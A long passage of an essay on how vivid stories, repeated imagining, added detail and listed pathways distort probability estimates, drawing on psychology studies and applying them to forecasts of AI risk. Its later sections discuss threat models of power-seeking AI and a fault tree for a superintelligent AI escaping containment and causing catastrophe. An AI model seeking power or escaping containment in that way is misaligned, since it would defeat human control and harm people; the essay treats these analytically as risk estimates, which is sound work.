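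In these studies people could imagine the events fairly easily, so just thinking about an event might have made it seem more likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprinted from 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested what happens when imagining is difficult. Most people can easily imagine having a headache, but few know what an inflamed liver would feel like. Imagining a disease made it seem more likely when it was easy to imagine and less likely when it was hard. If only thinking about the disease mattered, the estimates should have risen in both cases. This is the best evidence in the early research that ease itself plays a part.

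The wording of a statistic may also influence what people imagine. In 2004 Jonathan Koehler and Laura Macchi gave mock jurors written murder cases in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. The jurors gave more weight to the possibility of a coincidence when the match statistic was worded in a way that made it easy to imagine other people who would also match. For example, a match rate of 0.0001 per cent is the same as about five people in a city of five million, but a juror may find it easier to imagine other matching people when told about the five than when given the percentage.

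This evidence doesn't show that vividness has the same effect as ease. Missing a bus is easy to imagine but hardly vivid, while an elaborate and frightening scene may take some effort to imagine. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vivid presentation in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid information affects judgments more than dull information does. If the story of the AI takeover influenced its reader, it may have done so by giving him a sequence of events that led to the outcome, and the engineer's frightened face may have influenced him less than he would suppose.

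### Imagining the same event again

People often imagine the same event repeatedly, such as a job interview or an argument they expect to have. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, studied how this repetition affects how plausible the event seems. Thirty students at Boston University listed people, places and objects they knew well, and the researchers combined these at random. A week later, each student had 12.5 seconds to imagine each of 90 events that could happen in the next five years. Thirty of the events had to be positive, 30 negative and 30 neutral. For example, a prompt might call for a positive event involving a cousin, Fenway Park and a phone.

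The next day the students imagined half of the events three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 once more and rated each on scales from 1 to 5. Not counting the day before, they had then imagined half of the events once and the other half four times. The table gives the average ratings for plausibility and ease of imagining.

| Type of event | Plausibility, imagined once | Plausibility, four times | Ease, imagined once | Ease, four times |
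|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 4.02 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | 3.04 | 3.98 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 3.77 |

Repetition made the positive and negative events seem more plausible, but the small rise for neutral events could easily be due to chance. Yet the neutral events also became much easier to imagine. If that were enough to make an event seem more likely, their plausibility should have risen clearly too.

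The students rated plausibility, not probability. Szpunar and Schacter chose this measure because students might have given all the new, very specific events probabilities close to zero, which would have hidden any differences. The rise from 2.27 to 2.77 therefore doesn't show how much, if at all, the students' credences changed. A student might find an argument with her cousin at Fenway Park more plausible than before and still put its probability at 1 in 10,000.

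Repeated imagining also removed a difference that may have been informative. Students found events they had imagined once that day most plausible if neutral and least plausible if negative. When 15 of the students estimated what their next five years would contain, they put neutral events at 44 per cent, positive at 38 per cent and negative at 18 per cent, which is the same order. After four rounds of imagining, the three kinds of event seemed equally plausible. The students had learned nothing to suggest that negative events were as common as neutral ones, so repetition seems to have obscured a difference they already knew about.

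Szpunar and Schacter also found that, among the 30 students, those whose plausibility ratings for emotional events rose most tended to report larger rises in arousal (a correlation of 0.59), ease (0.42) and detail (0.38). Arousal is close to vividness in the sense of intensity, so intensity may matter more here than in the studies of vivid presentation. But with 30 people the differences between these correlations are uncertain, and the correlations don't show that arousal, ease or detail caused the rise in plausibility.

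The effect runs the other way for past events that did not happen. In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had students recall real events and then imagine them turning out differently. For example, one student remembered missing a film because a friend's credit card had failed, and imagined the card working. The next day, students imagined each alternative once or four times. The researchers analysed ratings from 30 students, only for alternatives they had not thought of before the study.

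Repetition again made the events easier to imagine and more detailed, but this time they seemed less plausible. The average plausibility rating fell from 2.89 to 2.59 for alternatives that improved on a bad event, from 3.02 to 2.86 for those that spoiled a good one, and from 3.93 to 3.86 for neutral ones. Ease rose from 3.52 to 3.96 for the alternatives to bad events, so greater ease and detail don't always make an event seem more likely.

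De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare an imagined alternative with what really happened. As they add detail, they notice more differences between the two, and the alternative seems less plausible. When they imagine the future, they have no real event to compare it with. This would also explain why people who repeatedly imagine a past event that never occurred can become more confident that it did, since they have no memory of a true event to compare it with. The explanation fits all three results, but the researchers did not test it directly. If it is right, comparing each step of his story with what companies and governments have usually done in such situations might make the reader less impressed by it.

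### How other memories supply the material

People also judge the likelihood of events they have never seen or read about. In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) propose that people imagine such events using memories of other events. Someone trying to imagine a death from a new disease might remember a relative's death from pneumonia. Their model turns this idea into an equation in three steps.

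Suppose that a person wants to estimate the probability of an event H. Each of her experiences, e, has some similarity to H, which we write as S(e), on a scale from 0 to 1. Thinking about H brings similar experiences to mind, but all her experiences compete for recall. The probability that she recalls a particular one is its share of the total similarity:

r(e) = S(e) / (sum of S over all her experiences)

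Once she has recalled an experience, she uses it to imagine H. The chance that she succeeds, σ(e), is higher for experiences more similar to H. To get her simulated estimate, we weight each chance of success by the probability of recalling that experience and add up the results:

simulated estimate = sum of r(e) × σ(e)

She may instead remember a statistic about H, in which case she simply reports it. If θ is the probability that she relies on experiences, the average estimate is

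estimate = (1 − θ) × statistic + θ × simulated estimate

Strictly, this is an average over many people with the same memories, since each reports either the statistic or a result based on experience. The second step contains the simulation heuristic because it uses the chance of successfully imagining H as if it were the probability of H. The person never asks whether that chance is a good guide to the probability.

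Ease of imagining can be a perfect guide to likelihood under special conditions. Suppose a person is judging how likely a bank is to fail, and that only banks that failed or survived come to mind, each with equal ease. Suppose also that only the failures help her imagine a failure. Her simulated estimate is then the proportion of remembered banks that failed, which is the base rate if her memory contains a fair sample of banks. But Bordalo and colleagues show that if other memories also come to mind and help her imagine the event, she will overestimate its likelihood when it is sufficiently rare, because she has few real examples to forget and many other memories that help her imagine it.

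### A depositor's memory, worked by hand

An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose a depositor wonders whether her bank will fail in the next year. The true rate for banks like hers is 1 in 100, and she is as likely to rely on experience as on this statistic, so θ is 0.5. She has only three relevant memories.

| Memory | Similarity, S | Chance of imagining the failure, σ | S × σ |
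|---|---|---|---|
| News footage of a queue outside a failing bank | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Her former employer's bankruptcy | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| The theft of her bank card | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.19 |

The similarities add up to 1, so each one is also the probability of recalling that memory. The simulated estimate is 0.19, and the final estimate is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.10. That is ten times the true rate, although none of her memories is false.

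Now suppose a thief takes her card again, which adds a fourth memory just like the third. The total similarity becomes 1.2, and the last column adds up to 0.20. Her simulated estimate falls to 0.20 / 1.2, or about 0.17, and her final estimate falls to about 0.09. This second unpleasant experience with money makes her less worried about her bank because it sometimes comes to mind in place of the news footage and does much less to help her imagine a failure.

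The simulated estimate is a weighted average, so a new memory raises it only if that memory's σ is above the current average. A new exam mark affects a student's average in the same way. If T is the total similarity of her old memories, the change is

S(e) × (σ(e) − old simulated estimate) / (T + S(e))

For the second theft, this is 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.19) / 1.2, or about −0.02. The first factor and the denominator are always positive, so the result has the same sign as the difference in brackets.

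Suppose that she reads a story about a bank run instead. Here we have to extend the model. Bordalo and colleagues include experiences that people learn about from the media, and they suggest that narratives can influence beliefs by reminding people of experiences they would otherwise neglect. They do not treat a fictional story as an experience in its own right. But if the story enters her memory on the same terms as the news footage, with a similarity of 0.8 and a σ of 0.55, her simulated estimate becomes

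(0.19 + 0.8 × 0.55) / (1.0 + 0.8) = 0.63 / 1.8 = 0.35

Her final estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The calculation uses how closely the story resembles a bank failure and how well it helps her imagine one, but not whether the story is true or how often such things happen. The story also takes attention from her other memories, so the probability that she recalls the real footage drops from 0.5 to 0.5 / 1.8, or about 0.28.

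If she then reads a second story of the same kind, her estimate rises only from 0.18 to 0.21, because the stories compete for recall and her average is already high. On this model, people should react most strongly to the first story they read about a danger.

The depositor had a statistic that kept her estimate down. For someone without one, θ is in effect 1, and the story would raise the estimate from 0.19 to 0.35, twice the depositor's increase. The reader of the AI story is in this position, because he has no accepted rate of AI takeovers to remember. With suitable numbers, the extended model could reproduce his move from 2 to 10 in 100, but so could many other accounts, and nobody has measured the similarities in his memory.

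### COVID-19 and cyberattacks

Bordalo and colleagues developed their model to explain three surveys from 2020, in which 4,525 Americans estimated how many out of 1,000 people infected with COVID-19 would die. The average answer was 8.6 per cent and the median was 3.3 per cent, while scientists at the time put the figure at about 0.68 per cent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1.2 to 11 per cent.

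Experiences that had little to do with the disease seemed to influence people's answers. Those who had been in hospital for some other reason during the past year gave an average estimate of 11.8 per cent, against 7.9 per cent for everyone else. People who had survived COVID-19 were more pessimistic about other people's chances, although one might expect survival to reassure them. According to the model, having had the disease made it easier for them to imagine someone dying from it.

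More surprisingly, people aged 18 to 30 put their own chance of dying, if infected, at 8 per cent on average, while people aged 69 and over put theirs at 3.6 per cent. The true figures were about 0.01 and 4.7 per cent. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that older people gave lower estimates because they have many more memories unrelated to COVID-19, which compete with memories of the disease, just as the stolen card competed with the news footage. Consistent with this, people who had lived through hardships such as poverty or military service gave lower estimates, other things being equal.

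The surveys also began with a question about how many Americans have red hair. People whose answers were in the highest third estimated the death rate at 12.2 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the lowest third. Bordalo and colleagues report that people with high red-hair estimates also tended to react more strongly to their experiences, including those that lowered estimates of the death rate. They take this as a sign of a higher θ rather than just a tendency to give large numbers.

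These results support the model less than they may seem to, because the researchers built it after seeing the main patterns. People's experiences were also not randomly assigned, so something else about those who had been in hospital could explain their answers. The experiences, age and background together accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in estimates.

In May 2023 they therefore ran a preregistered experiment in which 3,000 people estimated their chance of being seriously affected by a major cyberattack within five years. Three groups first answered questions about a past experience, if they had had it. The first group was asked about identity theft or a similar breach, the second about financial trouble, and the third about losing a loved one to illness. A fourth group received no reminder. At the end, everyone rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how similar various experiences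 were to a cyberattack. Identity theft averaged 5.95, financial trouble 3.22 and bereavement 1.95.

Among people who had been through the event mentioned, a reminder of identity theft raised estimates by 0.22 standard deviations. A reminder of financial trouble raised them by 0.12, although the evidence was weaker, and a reminder of bereavement had no clear effect. The effects follow the order of similarity, as the model predicts. People learned nothing about cyberattacks from the reminders. Past identity theft may be relevant evidence about a person's exposure to online crime, but someone who had already taken it into account would have had no reason to change her estimate when a survey mentioned it.

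Even bereavement had an effect among people who rated it as relatively similar to a cyberattack. This fits the model, but people rated similarity after giving their estimates, so those who had just given a high estimate may have looked for a connection. The evidence that memories compete with each other was also weaker than the evidence that similarity matters. In the full sample, the competition effect could easily have been due to chance. It was clear only among people who gave above-median answers to a separate question about snowy cities, which the researchers took as a sign of greater reliance on experience.

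### Narratives and language models

People now also ask language models for probabilities, and a narrative might shift those too. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested 16 models on 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop planning to sell online. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100 per cent, but in one example GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72 per cent chance of passing and a 20 per cent chance of not passing, a total of 92 per cent.

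For 14 of the 16 models, the two answers added up to more than 100 on average, and Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. But the sum would also exceed 100 if a model overestimated whichever outcome the question mentioned, good or bad. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that this happened with GPT-5.4-mini, whose answers averaged about 57 per cent for the good outcomes and 56 for the bad ones. This pattern has less to do with optimism than with the effect Carroll found, in which people thought an outcome likelier after being asked to consider it. When a scenario stated the base rate, all the models reported it correctly, much as the depositor's estimate would be right if she always remembered the statistic.

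Cho and Koshiyama tested the effect of narrative by adding one favourable or unfavourable sentence to each scenario and comparing the answers of two models. A favourable sentence raised the estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The difference between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These shifts are large, but they may be partly or wholly justified. One of the favourable sentences reported that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly, which is a good reason to expect her to pass. The scenarios have no known true probabilities, so nobody can say whether a 20-point shift is too large. Another of Cho and Koshiyama's tests is more concerning. When they strengthened the evidence in a scenario step by step, five models moved their estimates in the wrong direction in 28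 to 33 per cent of the English comparisons. Testing whether vividness alone affects a model's estimates would require adding sentences that contain no evidence about the outcome, such as a description of rain on the exam hall windows.

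## How added detail and listed pathways change a probability estimate

Each added detail makes a story less probable as a whole, yet many people find the longer version easier to believe. People also tend to raise their estimate of an event's probability after reading a list of ways it could happen, while a list of steps that must all succeed first can lower their estimate. So the reader of the AI story could reach very different estimates from the same knowledge, depending on how someone described the takeover.

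### Floods, invasions and the price of oil

In April 1982, nine years after their paper on availability appeared, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. One half considered a massive flood somewhere in North America in which more than 1,000 people drown. The other half considered an earthquake in California that causes a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown. By the conjunction rule, the earthquake and the flood together cannot be more probable than the flood. But the students put the flood at 2.2 per cent on average, and the earthquake and flood at 3.1 per cent. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.)

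That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union a 0.14 per cent chance. Another group gave a 0.47 per cent chance, more than three times as high, to such a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The forecasters also thought a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption less likely (0.22 per cent) than the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36 per cent). Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this gap was smaller because anyone who thinks about a large fall in consumption will think of a price rise anyway.

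A person who breaks the conjunction rule commits the conjunction fallacy. As a group, the forecasters gave the more detailed forecast the higher probability, though none of them committed the fallacy individually, since each saw only one version. Many of them used scenarios in their work.

### Why a cause makes an event seem likelier

The best-known example of the conjunction fallacy involves no forecasting. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a type. Linda sounds like a feminist and not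 much like a bank teller. When the question gave only her age and sex, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

A causal link can have the same effect. The researchers told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random and asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second was chosen by 58 per cent. In another version, the second statement said that Mr F. had had a heart attack and that Mr G., an unrelated man in the survey, was over 55. Only 29 per cent chose it. The extra fact was just as common in both versions, but Mr G.'s age does not help explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

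Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can make an event seem more likely. Students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered smuggler under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When the description added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did. He could have killed the employee for other reasons, such as revenge, so specifying the motive can only lower the probability. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises people's estimates most reliably when it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to them.

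They think people make this mistake because it is easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely it is that both will happen. The first probability is often high, and it raises their estimate of the second. For example, a bank may well fail once its depositors are queuing to withdraw their money, but that doesn't make it likely that depositors will queue and the bank will fail. Similarly, each event in the AI story followed naturally from the last, so the reader could find every link convincing without asking how probable the whole chain was.

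Knowing the subject does little to prevent the error. Doctors ranking patients' likely symptoms broke the conjunction rule in 91 per cent of direct comparisons. Statistical training helps when the comparison is obvious. Only 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy in one version of the Linda problem. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce the error, so these percentages don't measure how often people make it in ordinary life.

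### Whether people misread the question

People who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active feminist" may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, they break no rule of probability by judging the second more probable. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that this answer is a fallacy only if the person took "bank teller" to include feminist bank tellers. They went back to four of the original tasks to see how people had interpreted the words. Other critics argue that "probable" has several everyday meanings, and that people sensibly pick one that makes the description of Linda relevant.

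Tversky and Kahneman had expected the first objection. They reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said no. To avoid the word "probable", they had students choose a sequence of die rolls and offered them $25 if it came up. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose a sequence that consisted of another available sequence plus one extra roll, so it could win only if the shorter one also did.

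The critics have better evidence in the heart attack problem. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. Of the respondents, 65 per cent gave the second a higher figure, which is an error because the second group is part of the first. When the questions asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 per cent made the error. This fell to 11 per cent among people who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think counting individual men helps people see that one group lies inside the other, while their critics think the new wording makes the question clearer. On either explanation, people can guard against the error by asking themselves how many cases out of 100 they mean.

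Neither objection explains the forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the first group never saw the version with the invasion, so nobody in it could have read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion".

However, the comparison between groups does not show which estimate was wrong. The forecasters who read about the invasion may have put the chance too high because the story was compelling, or those who read only about the suspension may have put it too low because they did not think of an invasion. The same doubt applies to the reader's change from 2 to 10 in 100.

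### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory of probability judgment that allows for both errors. In *Support Theory* (1994) they propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description attracts a certain amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When a person judges how probable it is that A is true rather than B, her answer is

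P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description means replacing a general term with a list of the things it covers. Brenner and Koehler describe this as turning an implicit "or" into an explicit one. For example, "an accident" becomes "a car crash, a fall, a drowning or any other accident". The two phrases cover the same deaths, but people usually find more support for the list, because it reminds them of kinds of accident they had overlooked or makes the familiar kinds more prominent.

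In one experiment, people estimated the probability that a randomly chosen American had died of various causes. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave 58 per cent on average. Others gave averages of 18 per cent for cancer, 22 for heart disease and 33 for other natural causes, for a total of 73. Since about nine in ten American deaths are natural, the people who judged the causes separately came closer to the truth. But judging the parts separately also raises the total when people's estimate for the whole is already too high, and then it takes them further from the truth.

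The theory also explains how a person's probabilities can add up to more than 1. Suppose a detective has four suspects, exactly one of them guilty, with equally strong evidence against each. Each named suspect gets support of 1, but "one of the other three" gets only 2 instead of 3 because it names nobody. Judging the suspects one at a time, the detective gives each a probability of 1 / (1 + 2), or a third, and the four probabilities add up to 4/3. If he names all three alternatives each time, he gives each suspect 1 / (1 + 3), or a quarter, and the probabilities add up to 1. When there are only two possibilities, the theory predicts that the probabilities will add up to 1, because he compares the same two descriptions whichever he starts with.

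When people judge the probabilities of competing hypotheses separately, the total often exceeds 100%. Tversky and Koehler found that this excess is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. It also grows when the evidence fits several hypotheses at once. For example, a clue that implicates four suspects equally should not change a detective's probabilities, but it tends to raise them all.

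Invented numbers illustrate how the story might have changed the reader's estimate. Before he read it, "an AI takeover" had support of 1 and "no takeover" had support of 49, so his estimate was 0.02. For the estimate to rise to 0.10, the story had to raise support for a takeover to about 5.4, while "no takeover" remained a single vague phrase with support of 49. Suppose he then lists ways a takeover might not happen, such as the systems remaining too weak, engineers catching the problem in testing, or companies withdrawing the systems after a smaller accident. If the list doubles the support for "no takeover" to 98, his estimate falls back to about 0.05, even though making the list only reminded him of things he already knew about AI.

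Later experimenters found that unpacking can also lower an estimate if the listed examples are unusual members of the category. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, although it must be at least as likely as either. They ruled out the explanation that people take "or" to mean "one but not both", and think people average the two likelihoods instead. A depositor who hears that her bank might fail because of bad loans or a flooded computer room may therefore worry less than one who hears only about the loans.

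### Experts who imagine too many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades comparing political experts' forecasts with what happened. He also had some of these experts do scenario exercises, which consultants often recommend as a cure for narrow thinking, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One exercise was about the future of Canada, at a time when Quebec might have seceded, and another was about the future of Japan. The experts divided broad outcomes into more specific ones and thought about how each could come about. The probabilities they then gave to the specific outcomes added up to well over 1.

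The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among those he called hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. The foxes were better forecasters in his other tests. But because they can easily see how almost anything might happen, they assign too high a probability to each scenario.

An expert whose probabilities add up to 1.5 could divide each by 1.5. They would then add up to 1, but they would still depend on how finely she had split each outcome. Suppose she gives 0.6 to Canada staying together and 0.3 to each of three ways it could break up. The corrected probability of a break-up is 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.6. If she had thought of a break-up as one outcome, she might have given it 0.4. She needs evidence about how often countries in such a position break up to tell whether listing the three ways reminded her of something real or only gave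 her more to imagine.

### How a list of steps can make an estimate too low

A person who knows about the conjunction fallacy may try to avoid it by listing every step that an outcome requires and multiplying the probabilities. If she gives each of six steps a probability of 0.8, the outcome's probability is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. This is correct if the outcome needs all six steps and each 0.8 is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened, but both conditions are easy to overlook.

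Suppose that a homeowner needs a builder to finish six jobs on time if her kitchen is to be ready by Christmas. Half the builders in her town are reliable and finish 98 per cent of jobs on time. The others finish 62 per cent. She doesn't know which kind she has hired, so her probability for any one job, considered alone, is 0.8. But the chance that all six are on time is

0.5 × 0.98⁶ + 0.5 × 0.62⁶ ≈ 0.47

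This is nearly twice 0.26, because each job the builder finishes on time is evidence that he is reliable. After he has finished five on time, the probability that he will finish the sixth on time is about 0.95. If she estimates each step separately, without imagining that the earlier steps have already happened, the product of her estimates will be much too low.

The number of steps can also affect the estimate when it shouldn't. Someone who feels that 0.8 is a suitably cautious figure for any step will get 0.51 from three steps, 0.26 from six and 0.07 from twelve. Yet she could turn six steps into twelve just by splitting each in half, and to be consistent she would then have to give each half-step about 0.89. The outcome also may not depend on every step. If the homeowner's plan includes a new floor but she could cook just as well on the old one, a late floor should not lower her estimated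 chance of having a working kitchen by Christmas.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains a well-known estimate of the risk from AI. Carlsmith considered the worry that AI systems with the wrong objectives will seek power over people because power helps them achieve almost anything. He divided this worry into six premises about the years up to 2070. The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

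| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a workable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
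| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called his numbers unstable and warned of the same dangers as in the homeowner's sum. People may fail to imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the product. The conclusion could also be true even if some of the premises are false. For example, someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore described his product as a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and said he would probably add a percentage point or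 two.

As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weaker support than it seems because, as he acknowledged, he was used to the six-premise version and tried to keep his answers consistent. He also gave a good reason not to prefer short arguments automatically, which is that a person who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many things have to happen first.

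When he put low and high estimates into all six premises, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Small increases in the probabilities can double the product. If the first five rise to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, the product is 10.4 per cent, though none has risen by more than 12 percentage points. A general change of mood about AI could cause these increases, and so could a real discovery that bears on all five premises.

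The 5 per cent figure dates from 2021, and developments since then have supported his first two premises. By October 2026, companies were selling AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks on computers, so the 20 per cent chance he gave to incentives being weak looks too high. The fifth and sixth premises are still unsettled and could remain so until 2070.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

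Two years later, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the same method to estimate the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. They define it as AGI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They put the chance at 0.4 per cent, while the judges of the contest they wrote for put it between about 10 and 45 per cent.

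Five of the ten steps are achievements. Researchers invent the necessary algorithms (60 per cent) and find a way for the systems to learn faster than humans (40 per cent). The cost of running the systems falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person (16 per cent). Engineers develop cheap, capable robots (60 per cent), and industry greatly expands the production of chips and electricity (46 per cent). The other five steps are avoiding a delay from regulation (70 per cent), from caution prompted by AI itself (90 per cent), from war (70 per cent), from pandemics (90 per cent) and from a severe depression (95 per cent).

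Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and defend theirs against two objections. They say they did not leave out other routes, because the steps are general and don't assume any particular kind of algorithm. They also say they took the earlier steps into account when they estimated the later ones. For instance, in a world on its way to AGI, they expect faster construction of chip factories, but also more regulation and a higher risk of war.

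One can test the second defence by supposing that the first three steps have succeeded. Machines can then do the thinking part of nearly any job, learn faster than people, and cost less than $25 an hour. On the paper's numbers, the chance that they go on to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 is still only

0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

This will seem too low to someone who thinks such machines would quickly help to design robots and build power stations, but it may seem reasonable to someone who thinks factories take many years to build, whoever designs them. The list of steps helps people find where they disagree about the facts, even if they reject the 0.4 per cent.

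Some of the estimates already look dated. By October 2026, AI systems had advanced rapidly in mathematics and programming, and technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Both developments make the steps on algorithms and on chips and power more likely to succeed. Neither a war over Taiwan nor a severe depression had stopped this progress. But no system could do nearly all human work for $25 an hour, and there were no cheap robots able to do most physical jobs. If the first two steps had succeeded, the estimate would rise from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent, and it would reach 10 per cent only if the cost step had succeeded too.

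The paper's low estimate is also weak evidence about danger, because transformative AGI, as the paper defines it, is a very demanding outcome. Carlsmith's first premise requires only systems that beat the best humans at some set of powerful tasks, such as strategy or persuasion. Such a system could fall short of the paper's definition because it might cost far more than $25 an hour and be unable to mend a roof.

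### Trees with "and" and "or" branches

Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge an outcome by telling a story about it favour outcomes that come about through a sequence of likely steps, and neglect equally probable outcomes that could come about in many ways, each of them unlikely. For example, it is easy to imagine a careful plan succeeding, but many different mishaps could ruin it, and a list of the plan's steps leaves them out. Engineers who study nuclear power plants instead use fault trees, which start from an accident and work back through everything that could lead to it. Each branch shows whether an event requires all the conditions below it ("and") or any one of them ("or").

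Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and causes a global catastrophe. Near the top are six conditions joined by "and": such an AI must be possible, somebody must build the first version, attempts to contain it must fail, its designers must fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and it must not be deterred from acting on unsafe ones.

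Below these conditions, the tree branches. People could build the first version by designing something new or by copying a human brain in software. To copy a brain, they would have to scan it, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model, so an "or" branch leads to an "and" branch. Barrett and Baum also included boxes for "other" designs and "other" failures to cover routes that nobody has described. They assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

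Each row in the invented example below is one route by which a bank could fail within a year. The steps within a row are joined by "and", and the rows are joined by "or". Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps in that row have happened.

| Route | Steps | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | A damaging rumour spreads; enough depositors withdraw their money; the bank cannot raise cash in time | 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.30 | 0.003 |
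| Bad loans | Losses exceed the bank's reserves; nobody rescues it | 0.02 × 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Fraud | An employee steals a very large sum; the bank cannot absorb the loss | 0.004 × 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Anything else | | | 0.001 |
| Any route | | Sum of the above | 0.010 |

The sum is correct only if a bank can't fail by more than one route at once. If the routes were independent and could occur together, the total would be 0.00997, which is almost the same.

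The earlier story about the queue outside the savings bank is a much more specific version of the route in the first row. Suppose that half of the rumours that bring down a bank are false, a fifth concern property loans, a fifth of such banks close on a Thursday, and it rains on three days in ten. If these details are independent, the probability of a failure that matches the story is 0.003 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.000018. The bank is more than 500 times as likely to fail at all as to fail in that way. Yet the details don't make failure less likely, because a bank can also fail on a dry Monday after a true rumour. Someone who multiplied them into her estimate of failure would be wrongly treating them as requirements for failure.

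In the tree, a convincing story about one route should change the total only by as much as it changes the probability of that route. If a depositor reads about the queue and comes to believe, with good reason, that depositors are twice as likely to panic as she had thought, the 0.10 in the second step becomes 0.20. The probability of a run that ends in failure doubles from 0.003 to 0.006, but her estimate of the probability that the bank fails rises only from 0.010 to 0.013.

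Connections between events also affect the probabilities in a tree. A recession, for example, might start rumours and ruin borrowers in the same year. If two steps in one row tend to happen together, multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a figure for the row. If two rows tend to happen together, adding their probabilities gives too high a total, because some failures are counted twice. Two rows with a probability of 0.1 each give a total of 0.2 if they never coincide, 0.19 if they are independent, and 0.1 if they always coincide.

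For an AI catastrophe, people may not even know how to connect the branches. Barrett and Baum were unsure whether safety measures built into an AI beforehand and measures taken while it improves itself must both fail before its goals become unsafe, or whether one failure would be enough, so they marked the junction "AND/OR?". If each measure has a 0.3 chance of failing, independently of the other, the probability of unsafe goals is 0.09 if both must fail and 0.51 if one failure is enough.

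## Vivid scenarios in arguments about AI risk

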